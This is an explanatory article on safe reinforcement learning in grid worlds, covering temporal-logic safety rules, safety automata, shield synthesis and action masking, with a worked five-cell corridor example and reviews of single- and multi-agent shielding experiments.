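# Safe reinforcement learning in grid worlds with temporal-logic shields and action masking

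## Grid worlds, temporal logic and forbidden actions

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error without breaking certain rules, ideally including during training. Much of the research uses grid worlds, small maps of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time past walls, pits and other hazards. Grid worlds are toy problems, but a researcher can list every state of a small one and check by calculation whether a safety claim is true, which nobody can do for a busy road.

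This research uses two techniques to forbid actions, shields and action masks. A shield blocks unsafe actions, and researchers compute it from a rule and a model of the world. An action mask is a yes-or-no list that marks which actions the agent may choose now. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, computed shields for learning agents from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analysed masks, which game-playing programs already used to exclude invalid actions rather than unsafe ones.

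### A corridor of five cells

The world is a row of cells, A to E, and the agent starts at A. It has three actions: west, stay and east.

```
   A       B       C       D       E
 start    bomb    ice     ice     pit
```

An agent that tries to move west from A stays at A. C and D are ice, where every action moves the agent one cell east. The agent must never enter E or spend more than two consecutive steps on B. The limit on B comes from Alshiekh and colleagues, who set it for a robot in a nine-by-nine grid with four bombs.

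The corridor is a simple Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, rewards and random transitions that depend only on the current state and action. Its states are the cells, and its transitions involve no chance, although an MDP's transitions usually do. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a delivery drone on a grid with wind. If the drone chooses north in one cell, it moves north with probability p and drifts diagonally into a building with probability 1 − p.

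A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, often a probability for each action in each state. Learning aims at a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent does not know the transitions or the rewards in advance. It acts, observes the new state and the reward, adjusts its policy and tries again.

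### Why a penalty comes too late

The obvious way to keep the agent out of the pit is to penalize it for falling in. Suppose a coin on C gives a reward of 1, entering E gives a penalty of 10 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. Going east from B then earns 1 − 0.81 × 10 = −7.1, while moving back and forth between A and B earns 0. The best policy therefore stays off the ice, and the penalty seems to work.

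The agent still falls during learning. In Q-learning, which Alshiekh and colleagues used in their grid worlds, the agent keeps a table with an estimate of the return for each pair of state and action. In the simplest version, each step replaces the estimate for the action just taken with the reward received plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. If all estimates start at 0 and the agent always picks the action with the highest one, the estimate for east at B is 1 once the agent has found the coin. The agent then slides on to D and falls, which lowers the estimate for the action it took there to −10. The other two actions at D still have estimates of 0, and the update at C uses only the best of the three. It therefore takes three falls to lower the estimates for all three actions at D, and three more to lower those at C. The estimate for east at B drops to −7.1 only on the seventh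 trip, when the agent is already on the ice.

A penalty of 1,000 would not prevent any of the seven falls. A penalty of 1 would be worse, because 1 − 0.81 is positive and the best policy would be to take the coin and fall in every time. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes the same dilemma in robot movement, where low collision penalties can lead to reckless motion and high ones can discourage exploration.

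A learner that already knew how ice works would need fewer falls, but someone would have to supply that knowledge beforehand. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue that without prior knowledge, an agent that learns no model of its world avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar. They tested whether a few bad experiences would be enough in the Atari game Pong, where they counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen and set the penalty well above the best score the agent could earn. The rate of catastrophes fell, then levelled off above zero.

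The cause appears to have been catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a neural network learned earlier. Saunders and colleagues measured how often an agent still attempted the forbidden move with a blocker in place. The agent made 0.012 attempts per episode while it was still learning and its choices were partly random. Always choosing the most probable action while learning continued did not help, and the rate was 0.079. The attempts stopped only when learning was also switched off. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten.

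The pattern seen in the 2017 agents also appears in more recent work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent on a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for entering the lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Because the reward and penalty were the same size, a short path may have been worth some risk of slipping.

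A more careful variant scores accidents separately from the reward and limits that score. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, object that such limits hold only on average. A limit of 0.01 falls per run allows, on average, one fall every hundred runs. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning more strictly, requiring the rule to hold both during learning and afterwards. Someone must therefore state the rule separately from the reward, and precisely enough for a machine to check it.

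### The rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs by means of labels. Each state carries the set of basic statements that are true in it. In the corridor there are two such statements, *bomb*, which is true at B, and *pit*, which is true at E. The run A, B, B, A therefore produces the sequence "nothing, bomb, bomb, nothing", which logicians call a trace. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite trace, starting from its first position. Besides the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", it may use four operators:

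| Operator | Example | Meaning in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| X (next) | X bomb | the agent is on B one step from now |
| G (always) | G not pit | the agent is not in the pit now and never will be |
| F (eventually) | F bomb | the agent is on B now or at some later step |
| U (until) | (not pit) U bomb | the agent gets to B at some point and stays out of the pit before that |

Operators nest. XX bomb refers to the position two steps ahead, and a G in front of a formula applies it at every position of the trace. The corridor's rule consists of two formulas that must both hold:

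G not pit

G not (bomb and X bomb and XX bomb)

The second formula forbids three consecutive steps on the bomb anywhere in the run. Without the G, it would apply only to the first three steps.

Both formulas are safety properties, which means every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Goodall and Belardinelli define safety properties using bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a permitted trace, and in a safety property every forbidden trace has one. "Nothing, bomb, bomb, bomb" is a bad prefix for the corridor because the agent has already stood on the bomb for too long, whatever it does next.

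A liveness property, by contrast, is a rule that no finite run can violate, because the required event may still happen. *F goal* is the standard example in a grid world. *An introduction to model checking* uses the example of a lift that must eventually serve every request. An hour's wait does not prove that the lift has broken this rule. With a deadline, a finite run is enough to show a failure, so Koenighofer and colleagues count "reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property. The bomb rule is also a safety property, since it gives the agent a deadline for leaving B.

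It is often possible to recognise a safety property from the formula alone. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a university lecture, give a grammar for safety formulas: basic statements and their negations, joined by "and", "or", X and G, with no F and no U. The bomb rule fits once the "not" has moved inwards:

G (not bomb or X not bomb or XX not bomb)

Every formula of this shape is a safety property, but some safety properties do not fit the grammar. Alechina and Logan therefore slightly overstate the match when they present the grammar and the bad-prefix definition as equivalent. For example, "Do not go through the door before picking up the key" is a safety property if the key never has to be picked up, but G and X alone cannot express it. It needs a weak version of "until", in which the second event may never happen.

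### The rule as a counter

Since finite evidence is enough to prove a violation, a machine with finite memory can watch for it. Such a machine is a safety automaton. It has a finite set of states, a starting state and a table that gives the next state for each label it reads, and some of its states count as safe. A trace obeys the rule if the automaton visits only safe states while reading it. (Goodall and Belardinelli use the mirror image, an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. The content is the same.)

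For the corridor the automaton is a counter of consecutive steps on the bomb:

```
        bomb         bomb         bomb
  (0) -------> (1) -------> (2) -------> [error]

  neither bomb nor pit:  from 0, 1 or 2 back to 0
  pit:                   from 0, 1 or 2 to error
  any label:             from error to error
```

States 0, 1 and 2 are safe. On the run A, B, B, A, B, B, B, the counter goes through 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and then enters the error state, which it never leaves.

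A program can do this translation for any safety formula in LTL. Alechina and Logan give the size of the automaton as double exponential in the length of the formula, so in the worst case a slightly longer rule can produce a vastly larger automaton. The bomb rule is far from that worst case. If its limit were n steps instead of two, the counter would need n + 2 states.

Whether the agent may stay at B depends on how long it has been there, so the learner needs both the cell and the counter as input. A policy based only on the cell has to leave B at once on every visit, because any positive probability of staying creates some chance of three steps in a row. Goodall and Belardinelli make the general point that policies without memory may miss the required level of safety, or reach it only by earning less reward.

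The automaton encodes the rule but contains no information about how the world works, so it does not account for the ice. After the run A, B, C, the counter stands at 0, a safe state, and "nothing, bomb, nothing" is not a bad prefix, since many permitted traces begin that way. None of those traces can occur in this corridor, because the agent slides from C to D and then into the pit. To identify going east at B as the mistake, we have to combine the rule with a model of the world, which is the step that turns an automaton into a shield.

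### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

Moving east at B is an unsafe action. The agent can do it, but may then be unable to avoid violating the rule. Staying at B when the counter is at 2 is also unsafe, because it violates the rule immediately. An action is invalid if the rules of the game do not allow it in the current state. Researchers remove unsafe and invalid actions for different reasons.

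Huang and Ontañón mask invalid actions to speed up learning, and they don't use temporal logic. A strategy game offers different actions in different situations, but programmers usually give the agent a single list that covers all of them. For Dota 2 the list has 1,837,080 entries, and most are impossible at any given moment, for example because the agent lacks the gold for an item. In the small strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used for their experiments, the agent can usually give orders to just two units. If it picks a cell at random, it finds one of them with probability 0.125 on a four-by-four map and about 0.003 on a 24-by-24 map. Without a mask to rule out invalid actions, nearly all of its early attempts are wasted.

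Alshiekh and colleagues block unsafe actions to guarantee that a rule is followed. Besides the current state of the game, their shield has to account for everything that might happen later and, for a rule like the one about the bomb, what has already happened.

The same move can be invalid in one setting and unsafe in another. Huang and Ontañón give walking into a wall as an example of an invalid action, while for the robot in Alshiekh and colleagues' example, crashing into a wall violates the safety rule. In the corridor, moving west at A is legal and safe but achieves nothing. A designer could mask it to save time, but no guarantee would depend on the mask.

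Both kinds of restriction can reach the learner in the same form, despite their different purposes. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a pre-shield, which gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, and a post-shield, which replaces a forbidden action after the agent has chosen. With a finite set of actions, the pre-shield's list is an action mask. In the order west, stay, east, the corridor's mask at B is "yes, yes, no" when the counter is at 1 and "yes, no, no" when it is at 2. Pranger and Könighofer's software passes its pre-shield to the learning algorithm as such a mask, using a list of true and false values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the mask as one form a shield may take for discrete actions. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several common learning algorithms already have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, so a pre-shield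 can use them unchanged.

Shielding and action masking share a mechanism, so Huang and Ontañón's findings on training with masks are also relevant to shielded agents. The safety guarantee, however, depends entirely on how someone decides which actions the mask allows. For simplicity, Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of unit and attack target, so the agent could still give orders with impossible details. In their game, such an order wastes a turn. In the corridor, a mask that wrongly allows east at B lets the agent move onto the ice, where no later mask can help because every action has the same effect.

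## Computing a shield from a temporal-logic rule (2015–2018)

To find that going east at B is a mistake, a program has to reason backwards from the pit, across the ice, to the last cell where the agent can still turn round. Computer scientists have long treated such problems as games between a system and its environment. In 2015 two groups applied these games to problems close to safe learning: correcting faulty hardware while it runs, and having a robot learn an unknown reward without breaking a known rule.

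### A shield for a traffic light

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shield as a small component attached to a hardware design. Engineers may be unable to prove that a design obeys its critical rules because it is too complex or the supplier keeps the source code secret. The shield reads the design's inputs and outputs and replaces any output that would break a rule with a legal one in the same time step.

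Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not pass from one road to the other without a step of red for both. A shield that always showed red to both roads would obey these rules but be useless. They therefore require both correctness, which means the corrected system always obeys the rules, and minimum interference, which means the shield changes an output only when it has to and as little as possible. To test the shield, they planted a bug that made the controller switch green straight from the farm road to the highway in one rare situation. The shield showed red to both roads for one step and then let the controller's outputs through again.

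Choosing what a shield should do after a correction is hard because the shield can't determine which legal output the controller should have given. It therefore tracks every state that a legal output could have led to, until later outputs rule some of them out. The shield may deviate from the controller for at most k steps in a row. If the controller makes another mistake during those steps, the shield only enforces the rules, without keeping deviations small. This tracking adds to the time needed to compute a shield. Bloem and colleagues tried nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that controls which part of a chip may use a shared connection. Six took between 0.1 seconds and about four minutes, and the other three were unfinished after an hour. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) later let designers set a hard limit on how a shield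 may deviate, and minimized the accumulated deviation within that limit.

The traffic-light shield needs no model of the world, because the rules are about the lights and the shield controls the lights directly. The corridor's rule is about the agent's position, but a shield controls only the agent's actions. Someone therefore has to supply a model of how each action changes the position, including on ice.

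### Learning inside a safe strategy

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, start with a complete model of how actions change the world, so only the reward is unknown. Their program computes a strategy that may permit several actions in a state, removes all other actions, and lets the agent learn using the permitted ones. Every run still possible satisfies the temporal-logic rule, so the agent only has to learn how to earn reward.

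Ideally, the deletion removes nothing that the agent could have used safely. Wen and colleagues call a strategy maximally permissive if it satisfies the rule and allows every run that any other strategy satisfying the rule allows. Such a strategy always exists for a safety property but may not exist for a liveness property. In their smallest example, an agent earns 10 for each step it spends in one state but must eventually leave. It can stay for a thousand steps, or a million, and still satisfy the rule. A finite strategy that sets no limit on staying also allows the agent to stay forever, which breaks the rule, while any limit excludes some runs that satisfy it.

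They tested the method with two robots that take turns moving on a square grid. The controlled robot must never share a cell with the other one. It earns a reward of 1 whenever they are diagonally adjacent, but has to learn this by trial. On a four-by-four grid, the learned values matched the best that any strategy could guarantee against a hostile opponent. Computing the maximally permissive strategy took 0.10 seconds on a three-by-three grid and 300 seconds on a ten-by-ten grid, where the remaining game had 19,440 states.

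In another experiment, Wen and colleagues measured how much more reward the robot could earn under a more permissive rule. On the smallest grid, the robot also had to keep returning to one of two corners forever, which is a liveness property. They replaced this requirement with a deadline for the next visit, enforced by a counter. The best discounted reward the robot learned to earn was 8.09 with a counter limit of 4 and 9.86 with a limit of 20. Learning time rose from about 10 seconds to 276 because a looser rule leaves more to explore.

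In 2016, Sebastian Junges and colleagues adopted a similar framework for environments with chance, as Alshiekh and colleagues report.

### What Alshiekh and colleagues changed

Alshiekh and colleagues borrowed the idea of a separate component from the hardware shields and added a model of the environment. Their shield does not need to infer what a faulty controller should have done, because the learning agent observes the new state after every step and continues from there.

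Shielding differs from Wen and colleagues' method mainly in how much the model has to contain. If the corridor held ten coins, each of which the agent could pick up once, the MDP would need 1,024 times as many states to track every combination of remaining coins. The coins don't affect the pit or the bomb, so the shield's model can leave them out, and computing the shield takes the same amount of work as before.

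Alshiekh and colleagues also object that the earlier method does not work with function approximation, which replaces a table of estimates with a neural network or similar formula. This objection seems to apply more to the table-based learning algorithm than to the precomputed strategy, since a network can also choose from a list of permitted actions.

Computing the paper's shields took 2 seconds for the nine-by-nine grid with bombs and 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-nine grid with a moving opponent. These grid worlds hardly test the advantage of a small model, because their models were exact. The Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, is a better example. The learner received images of the screen, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers collected.

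### From the rule to the list of allowed actions

The construction has five steps.

1. Translate the rule into a safety automaton. For the corridor, this is the counter of steps on the bomb, with its error state.
2. Describe the environment by an abstraction, a simplified finite model. It is also an automaton, and it reads labels and actions. A label is whatever the shield observes of the current state, in the corridor the cell. On every run that the real environment can produce, the abstraction must stay in its safe states. It may also accept runs that never happen in reality.
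3. Combine the two automata into a safety game. A state of the game is a pair, one state from each automaton. The environment player picks a label, the agent picks an action, and both automata move on.
4. Compute the winning region W, the set of game states from which the agent can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does.
5. In each game state, allow exactly those actions after which the game is still in W.

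If g is the game state, l the current label and δ the function that gives the next game state, the last step reads:

allowed(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) is in W}

The fourth step contains the planning. The program begins with all safe states of the game and removes states in passes:

W₀ = all safe states

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ where some action leads into Wᵢ, whatever the environment does

When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set is W. This set is called a fixed point because another pass would leave it unchanged. The passes must end because there are finitely many states and removed states are never added back. According to Bloem and colleagues, a safety game can be solved in time linear in the number of states and transitions.

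The game can still be large, because the automaton for the rule can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Wen and colleagues identify a type of rule that avoids this growth. It combines a condition on the start with a G in front of a condition that involves only the present step and the next. "G not pit" has this form. The bomb rule doesn't, because it covers two steps ahead, but adding the counter to the state puts it in this form. The rule then requires only that the counter never reach its error state.

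### When the world contradicts the model

In the third step, the environment player may pick any label, including "pit" while the agent is at A. The agent could not avoid losing to such an opponent, so if these moves counted as ordinary moves, W would be empty and there would be no shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues therefore count a run that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the agent. A game state is safe if the rule's automaton is in a safe state or the abstraction has left its own safe states. They call the second kind a "paradise state" because the agent can no longer lose from there. The environment player gains nothing by making an impossible move, so the program only has to handle moves that the abstraction allows.

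Under this convention, the shield's guarantee that the agent won't break the rule holds only as long as the world matches the model. Suppose the modeller forgot the ice and described C and D as ordinary floor. The shield then allows east at B because, according to the model, the agent could walk back. At C, the agent chooses west but ends up at D. This contradicts the abstraction, so the game enters a paradise state and the shield allows every action.

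No shield could have helped at D, but a harmless surprise has the same effect. If the model includes the ice and a gust blows the agent from B back to A when it has chosen to stay, the run contradicts the abstraction. Taken literally, the construction then lifts all restrictions for the rest of the run, even though the model is right about everything near the pit. A practical system should treat the contradiction as a warning. For shields that tolerate some risk, Koenighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, if the agent ends up outside the winning region, and a similar one would make sense here.

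### Solving the corridor

In the corridor a game state is a cell together with the counter, and the environment player has no real choice. This table gives the next state for every safe state and action:

| Cell, counter | west | stay | east |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 | A, 0 | A, 0 | B, 1 |
| B, 1 | A, 0 | B, 2 | C, 0 |
| B, 2 | A, 0 | error | C, 0 |
| C, 0 | D, 0 | D, 0 | D, 0 |
| D, 0 | error | error | error |

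All five states start in the safe set, because none of them breaks the rule. The first pass removes D, where every action leads to the pit. It keeps C, because D was still in the set when the pass began. The second pass removes C, where every action leads to D. The third pass removes nothing, because the agent can always go west from A and from B. The winning region consists of A and both states of B.

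The allowed actions follow from the table. At A, the shield allows all three actions. On the first step at B, it allows west and stay. On the second step, it allows only west, because staying breaks the bomb rule and going east leaves the winning region.

A simpler program could check only whether the next state breaks the rule. East at B leads to C, which is not the pit, so the program would allow that move. It would also allow every action at C. At D it would forbid all three actions, leaving the agent with no legal move, but the agent would still slide into the pit. Checking three steps ahead would find the problem in this corridor but miss it on a longer strip of ice. The passes continue until they remove no more states, so nobody has to guess how far ahead to look.

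### When an opponent or the wind also moves

In most worlds, the agent's action does not fully determine the next state. Koenighofer and colleagues model the wind around their delivery drone as an opponent that can choose any movement the wind could cause, regardless of its probability. In one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, but in either case the wind may push it into the wall. The cell therefore counts as dangerous, even if the wind rarely blows that way.

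The agent must choose its action before it sees the opponent's move, so a state stays in the set only if a single action works against every reply.

Suppose a gust may carry the agent from B to C when the agent stays at B. The winning region remains the same because moving west is still reliable, but the shield no longer allows the agent to stay at B. If the gust can also carry the agent to C when it tries to move west, the third pass removes both states of B. A fourth pass removes nothing, since the agent can stay at A forever. The shield then forbids moving east at A, so the agent is safe but can't leave A.

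This can happen without a gust. A modeller who doesn't know whether B is slippery has to include both possibilities in the abstraction, and the game lets the environment choose between them. Including both restricts the agent's actions but doesn't make it less safe, whereas wrongly excluding a possibility, as the model without ice does, puts the agent at risk.

### The water tank

The main worked example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out at any time. The tank must not overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, which the LTL formula for closing expresses as follows:

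G ((open and X close) implies (XX close and XXX close))

A matching formula covers opening. The agent has to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre, and the rule's automaton has six. Their 600 pairs, plus one error state and one paradise state, give a game with 602 states. Computing the shield took less than a second. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so from 93 the level reaches 99 at worst. Without the three-second rule, the agent could still open the valve at about 97. The limit of 93 follows from the overflow limit, the wear limit and the worst-case flow.

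A game with 602 states is tiny. Koenighofer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

### Before or after the choice

With a pre-shield, the learner chooses from the set of allowed actions, and the shield then reads the choice to update its own state. A post-shield checks the learner's choice against the same set and, if the choice isn't allowed, executes a fixed action from the set instead. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both designs in the full version of the paper, but only the post-shield in the 2018 conference version.

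The post-shield works with learning algorithms that don't accept a mask, and even with an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. However, the shield may replace the action the agent chooses. On its second step at B, for example, the agent may pick east, move west and receive the reward for moving west. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that such replacements can slow exploration and blur the connection between an action and its reward.

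Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the first problem by letting the agent submit a ranking of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses one itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. On the first step at B, an agent that submits only "east" may move west, because the designer fixed west as the replacement. An agent that submits "east, stay, west" stays, since that is the safe action it ranked highest. Rankings can also speed up learning, because the agent can update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

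Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways to assign credit for the replaced action. Suppose again that the agent picks east on its second step at B and the shield executes west. Q-learning updates the estimate for west as usual. The agent can then record a punishment for east, say −1, and so learn to avoid that action without touching the ice. Alternatively, it can record the same reward for east that it received for going west. It then has no reason to avoid east and may keep choosing it forever, with the shield replacing it with west each time.

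Under both schemes, the shield has to stay in place after training. With shared credit, the learned policy may rely on the shield's replacement actions. Punishment discourages unsafe choices, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee the final policy will avoid them.

Koenighofer and colleagues later advised assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed. If the agent updates nothing else, the estimate for east keeps its initial value, which can cause a problem in tabular Q-learning. Suppose every step gives a small negative reward, so that all true values are negative. An initial estimate of 0 for east is then higher than the true value of any allowed action at B, and Q-learning spreads this overestimate to neighbouring states because its updates use the best estimate at the next state. With a pre-shield, the learner can avoid the problem by taking the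 best estimate among the allowed actions only.

### The proofs and their assumptions

The proof of correctness is by induction. The game starts in the winning region, every allowed action keeps it there, and the region contains only safe states. The rule's automaton therefore never enters its error state unless the run has already included behavior that the abstraction rules out. The proof holds for any learner, including one that is untrained, badly designed or hostile.

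A shield exists only if the game starts in the winning region, so there is none if the agent begins at C. Koenighofer and colleagues see no practical remedy for such cases except to relax the rule. The labels must also be right, because a shield that keeps a drone out of every state labelled "collision" can't make sure that a camera recognises the obstacle.

The same construction prevents deadlock, where the shield forbids every action. A state stays in the winning region only if it has an action that leads back into the region, so the shield always allows at least one action. The one-step check doesn't guarantee this, which is why it left no allowed action at D.

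Minimal interference takes more work to prove. If the shield forbids an action, then in the game the environment can force a violation after that action, using only moves that the abstraction permits. Alshiekh and colleagues construct another MDP in which all the moves that the abstraction permits at a given step are equally likely. Because the rule is a safety property, the forced violation happens within finitely many steps, so it has a positive probability in this MDP whatever the agent does afterwards. This MDP fits the abstraction just as the real environment does, so a shield that allowed the action would fail in at least one of the environments it has to cover.

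The result is weaker than its name suggests because the shield interferes as little as possible given only the abstraction. If B is not slippery after all, a shield for the gusty corridor forbids moves that are harmless in the real one. The probability of a violation can also be tiny. If the environment needs n moves to force the violation and has at most m options each time, the proof guarantees a probability of at least 1/mⁿ, which is about one in a million for ten moves with four options each. The shield still forbids the action, and only the later shields with risk thresholds can allow it.

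The last argument is that a shield doesn't stop a learning algorithm from converging. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the MDP and the shield into a product whose states each consist of a world state and a shield state. This product is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on it. The algorithm converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may collect less reward than an unsafe one. In the corridor, a shielded agent can't collect the coin, even if the penalty for the pit is small enough to make the fall worthwhile.

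The convergence guarantee, unlike the safety guarantee, requires the environment's probabilities to stay fixed and the post-shield to replace actions by the same rule throughout training. If an opponent changes its behavior during training, learning may not converge, but the shield still guarantees safety as long as the abstraction includes the opponent's moves. The post-shield may choose randomly among the safe actions, but the probabilities of its choices must not change over time, because otherwise the product of the environment and the shield is no longer an MDP.

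The learner must also observe the shield's state, so in the corridor it needs the counter as well as the cell. Alshiekh and colleagues allow an exception if the rule only forbids certain labels and the current label determines the state of the abstraction. "G not pit" on its own is such a rule, because the shield then forbids east at B on every visit and the agent needs to know only its cell.

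## Shielded agents in grid worlds, alone and in groups (from 2018)

The proofs guarantee that a shielded agent obeys its rule, but they don't show how quickly it learns or how much reward it eventually earns. Alshiekh and colleagues examined both questions in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank.

### One robot in two grids

In the 9-by-9 grid, a robot can move north, south, east or west and has to visit several coloured regions in a set order. It must not hit a wall, and the bomb rule from the corridor applies to each of the four bombs. In the 15-by-9 grid, the robot has two regions to visit and must not hit a wall or the opponent that circles the centre. In both grids, the robot receives a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a rule.

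The agents used tabular Q-learning with occasional random actions. Some submitted a single action to the post-shield, and others submitted a ranking of three. When the shield corrected an action, some agents recorded a penalty for the rejected action and others used shared credit.

Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards. In the nine-by-nine grid, an unshielded agent with an ordinary penalty eventually reached the same maximum reward as a shielded agent with a ranking of three, but learned more slowly. An unshielded agent with a large penalty never reached the maximum.

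In the 15-by-9 grid, only the shielded agent that submitted a ranking of three moves and recorded no penalties found the optimal path. The robot has four moves, so with a ranking of three, the shield always selects a safe move according to the agent's preferences rather than using the designer's fixed replacement. This may explain why the longer ranking did better, but not why the penalties worsened the results.

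Part of the gain in speed probably comes from the extra updates that a ranking allows, up to four in one step, but Alshiekh and colleagues did not measure their effect separately. The models of both grids were exact, so the shields never had to block a harmless move out of caution. The experiments therefore don't show how much reward an agent loses when its shield relies on a coarser model.

The driving simulation used a coarse model. A car had to circle a block clockwise without hitting a wall, and the shield received only the side on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The learner was a neural network that chose among eight headings. It learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

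Seaquest is the exception, because the agent performed no better with a shield than without one, and no worse. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent obeyed both rules, but perhaps they covered too little of what makes the game hard, since the submarine also has to dodge or destroy other objects. A shield can speed up learning if unsafe actions are a large part of the agent's difficulty, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

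### One shield for several robots

When several robots learn in the same grid, whether a move is safe depends on what the others do in the same step. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) first tried to prevent collisions with penalties alone. With independent Q-learning, in which each robot treats the others as part of the environment, no penalty they tried reliably prevented collisions. Higher penalties also made the robots take longer to reach their targets, and on two of the four maps the robots learned to stop pursuing the targets.

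Their first remedy was a central shield, a post-shield that checks the joint action, which is the list of actions the robots have chosen for the next step. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few robots' actions as possible, and penalizes only the robots whose actions it changed.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give the example of a row of six cells, with a blue robot on cell 3 and an orange one on cell 4. Each robot can move left, move right or stay. The shield's model records only the distance between the robots. If blue stays and orange tries to move left, they would collide, so the shield makes orange stay too. The safety rule must also forbid blue from moving right while orange moves left, because the robots would pass through each other. A rule that only forbade sharing a cell would not prevent this crash, since the robots never end a step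 in the same cell.

A central shield quickly becomes too large to compute as robots are added. On an open nine-by-nine grid, two robots have 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of positions, and four have about 43 million. With five actions per robot, the number of joint actions rises from 25 to 625. A coarse model, such as one that records only the distance in the row of six cells, delays this growth but doesn't stop it, because each new robot adds more distances. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on their grid maps.

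### Dividing the map

Their second method, factored shielding, divides the map among several shields. In the row of six cells, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, the orange robot must leave the second shield and join the first, and both shields must allow the move. If the blue robot is staying on cell 3, the first shield blocks the move and orange stays on cell 4. The second shield must therefore keep other robots out of cell 4 until orange has left. Each shield allows a fixed maximum number of robots in its region, so its size depends on that maximum rather than on the total number of robots.

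ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared the two methods on four maps with two robots each, using factored shields that covered blocks of three by three cells. A robot lost 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other robot, and earned 100 for reaching its target. For the shielded robots, the researchers used CQ-learning, in which a robot takes the other one into account only where conflicts occur. The table gives the average reward after 1,000 training episodes, with collisions in brackets:

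| Map | Independent Q-learning | CQ-learning | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | −10.20 (20.3) | 89.53 (0.4) | 93.85 (0) | 93.74 (0) |
| Pentagon | −19.17 (11.6) | 88.96 (0.2) | 88.44 (0) | 84.88 (0) |
| MIT | 77.33 (0) | 30.38 (0.9) | 73.94 (0) | 37.96 (0) |
| SUNY | −160.18 (72.6) | 84.78 (0.3) | 88.44 (0) | 83.77 (0) |

The collision counts appear to be totals over ten test episodes. With a penalty of 30 points per collision, 72.6 collisions per episode would have reduced the score by over 2,000 points, far more than the robots on the SUNY map lost.

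Both kinds of shield prevented every collision. Compared with unshielded CQ-learning, the central shield raised the reward on three maps and lowered it slightly on Pentagon. Rewards were lower with factored shields than with the central shield on every map. The gap was largest on MIT, where the robots needed only 1.6 more steps than under the central shield but earned 36 points less. Since each step deducts 1 point, the extra steps explain little of the gap, and the rest may come from hitting walls or from the shields' own penalties. MIT is also the map where unshielded independent Q-learning earned the most and had no collisions in the tests. Those tests don't guarantee that it will always avoid collisions, and the same method did very badly on the other three maps.

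With four robots, only factored shields were possible. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues switched to MADDPG, a method that uses neural networks, and to two navigation tasks with positions rounded to a fine grid. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded robots collided about 207 times in the first task and 14,419 in the second, while the shielded robots never collided. The unshielded robots earned more reward in the second task, but each collision reduced their reward by only 1 point.

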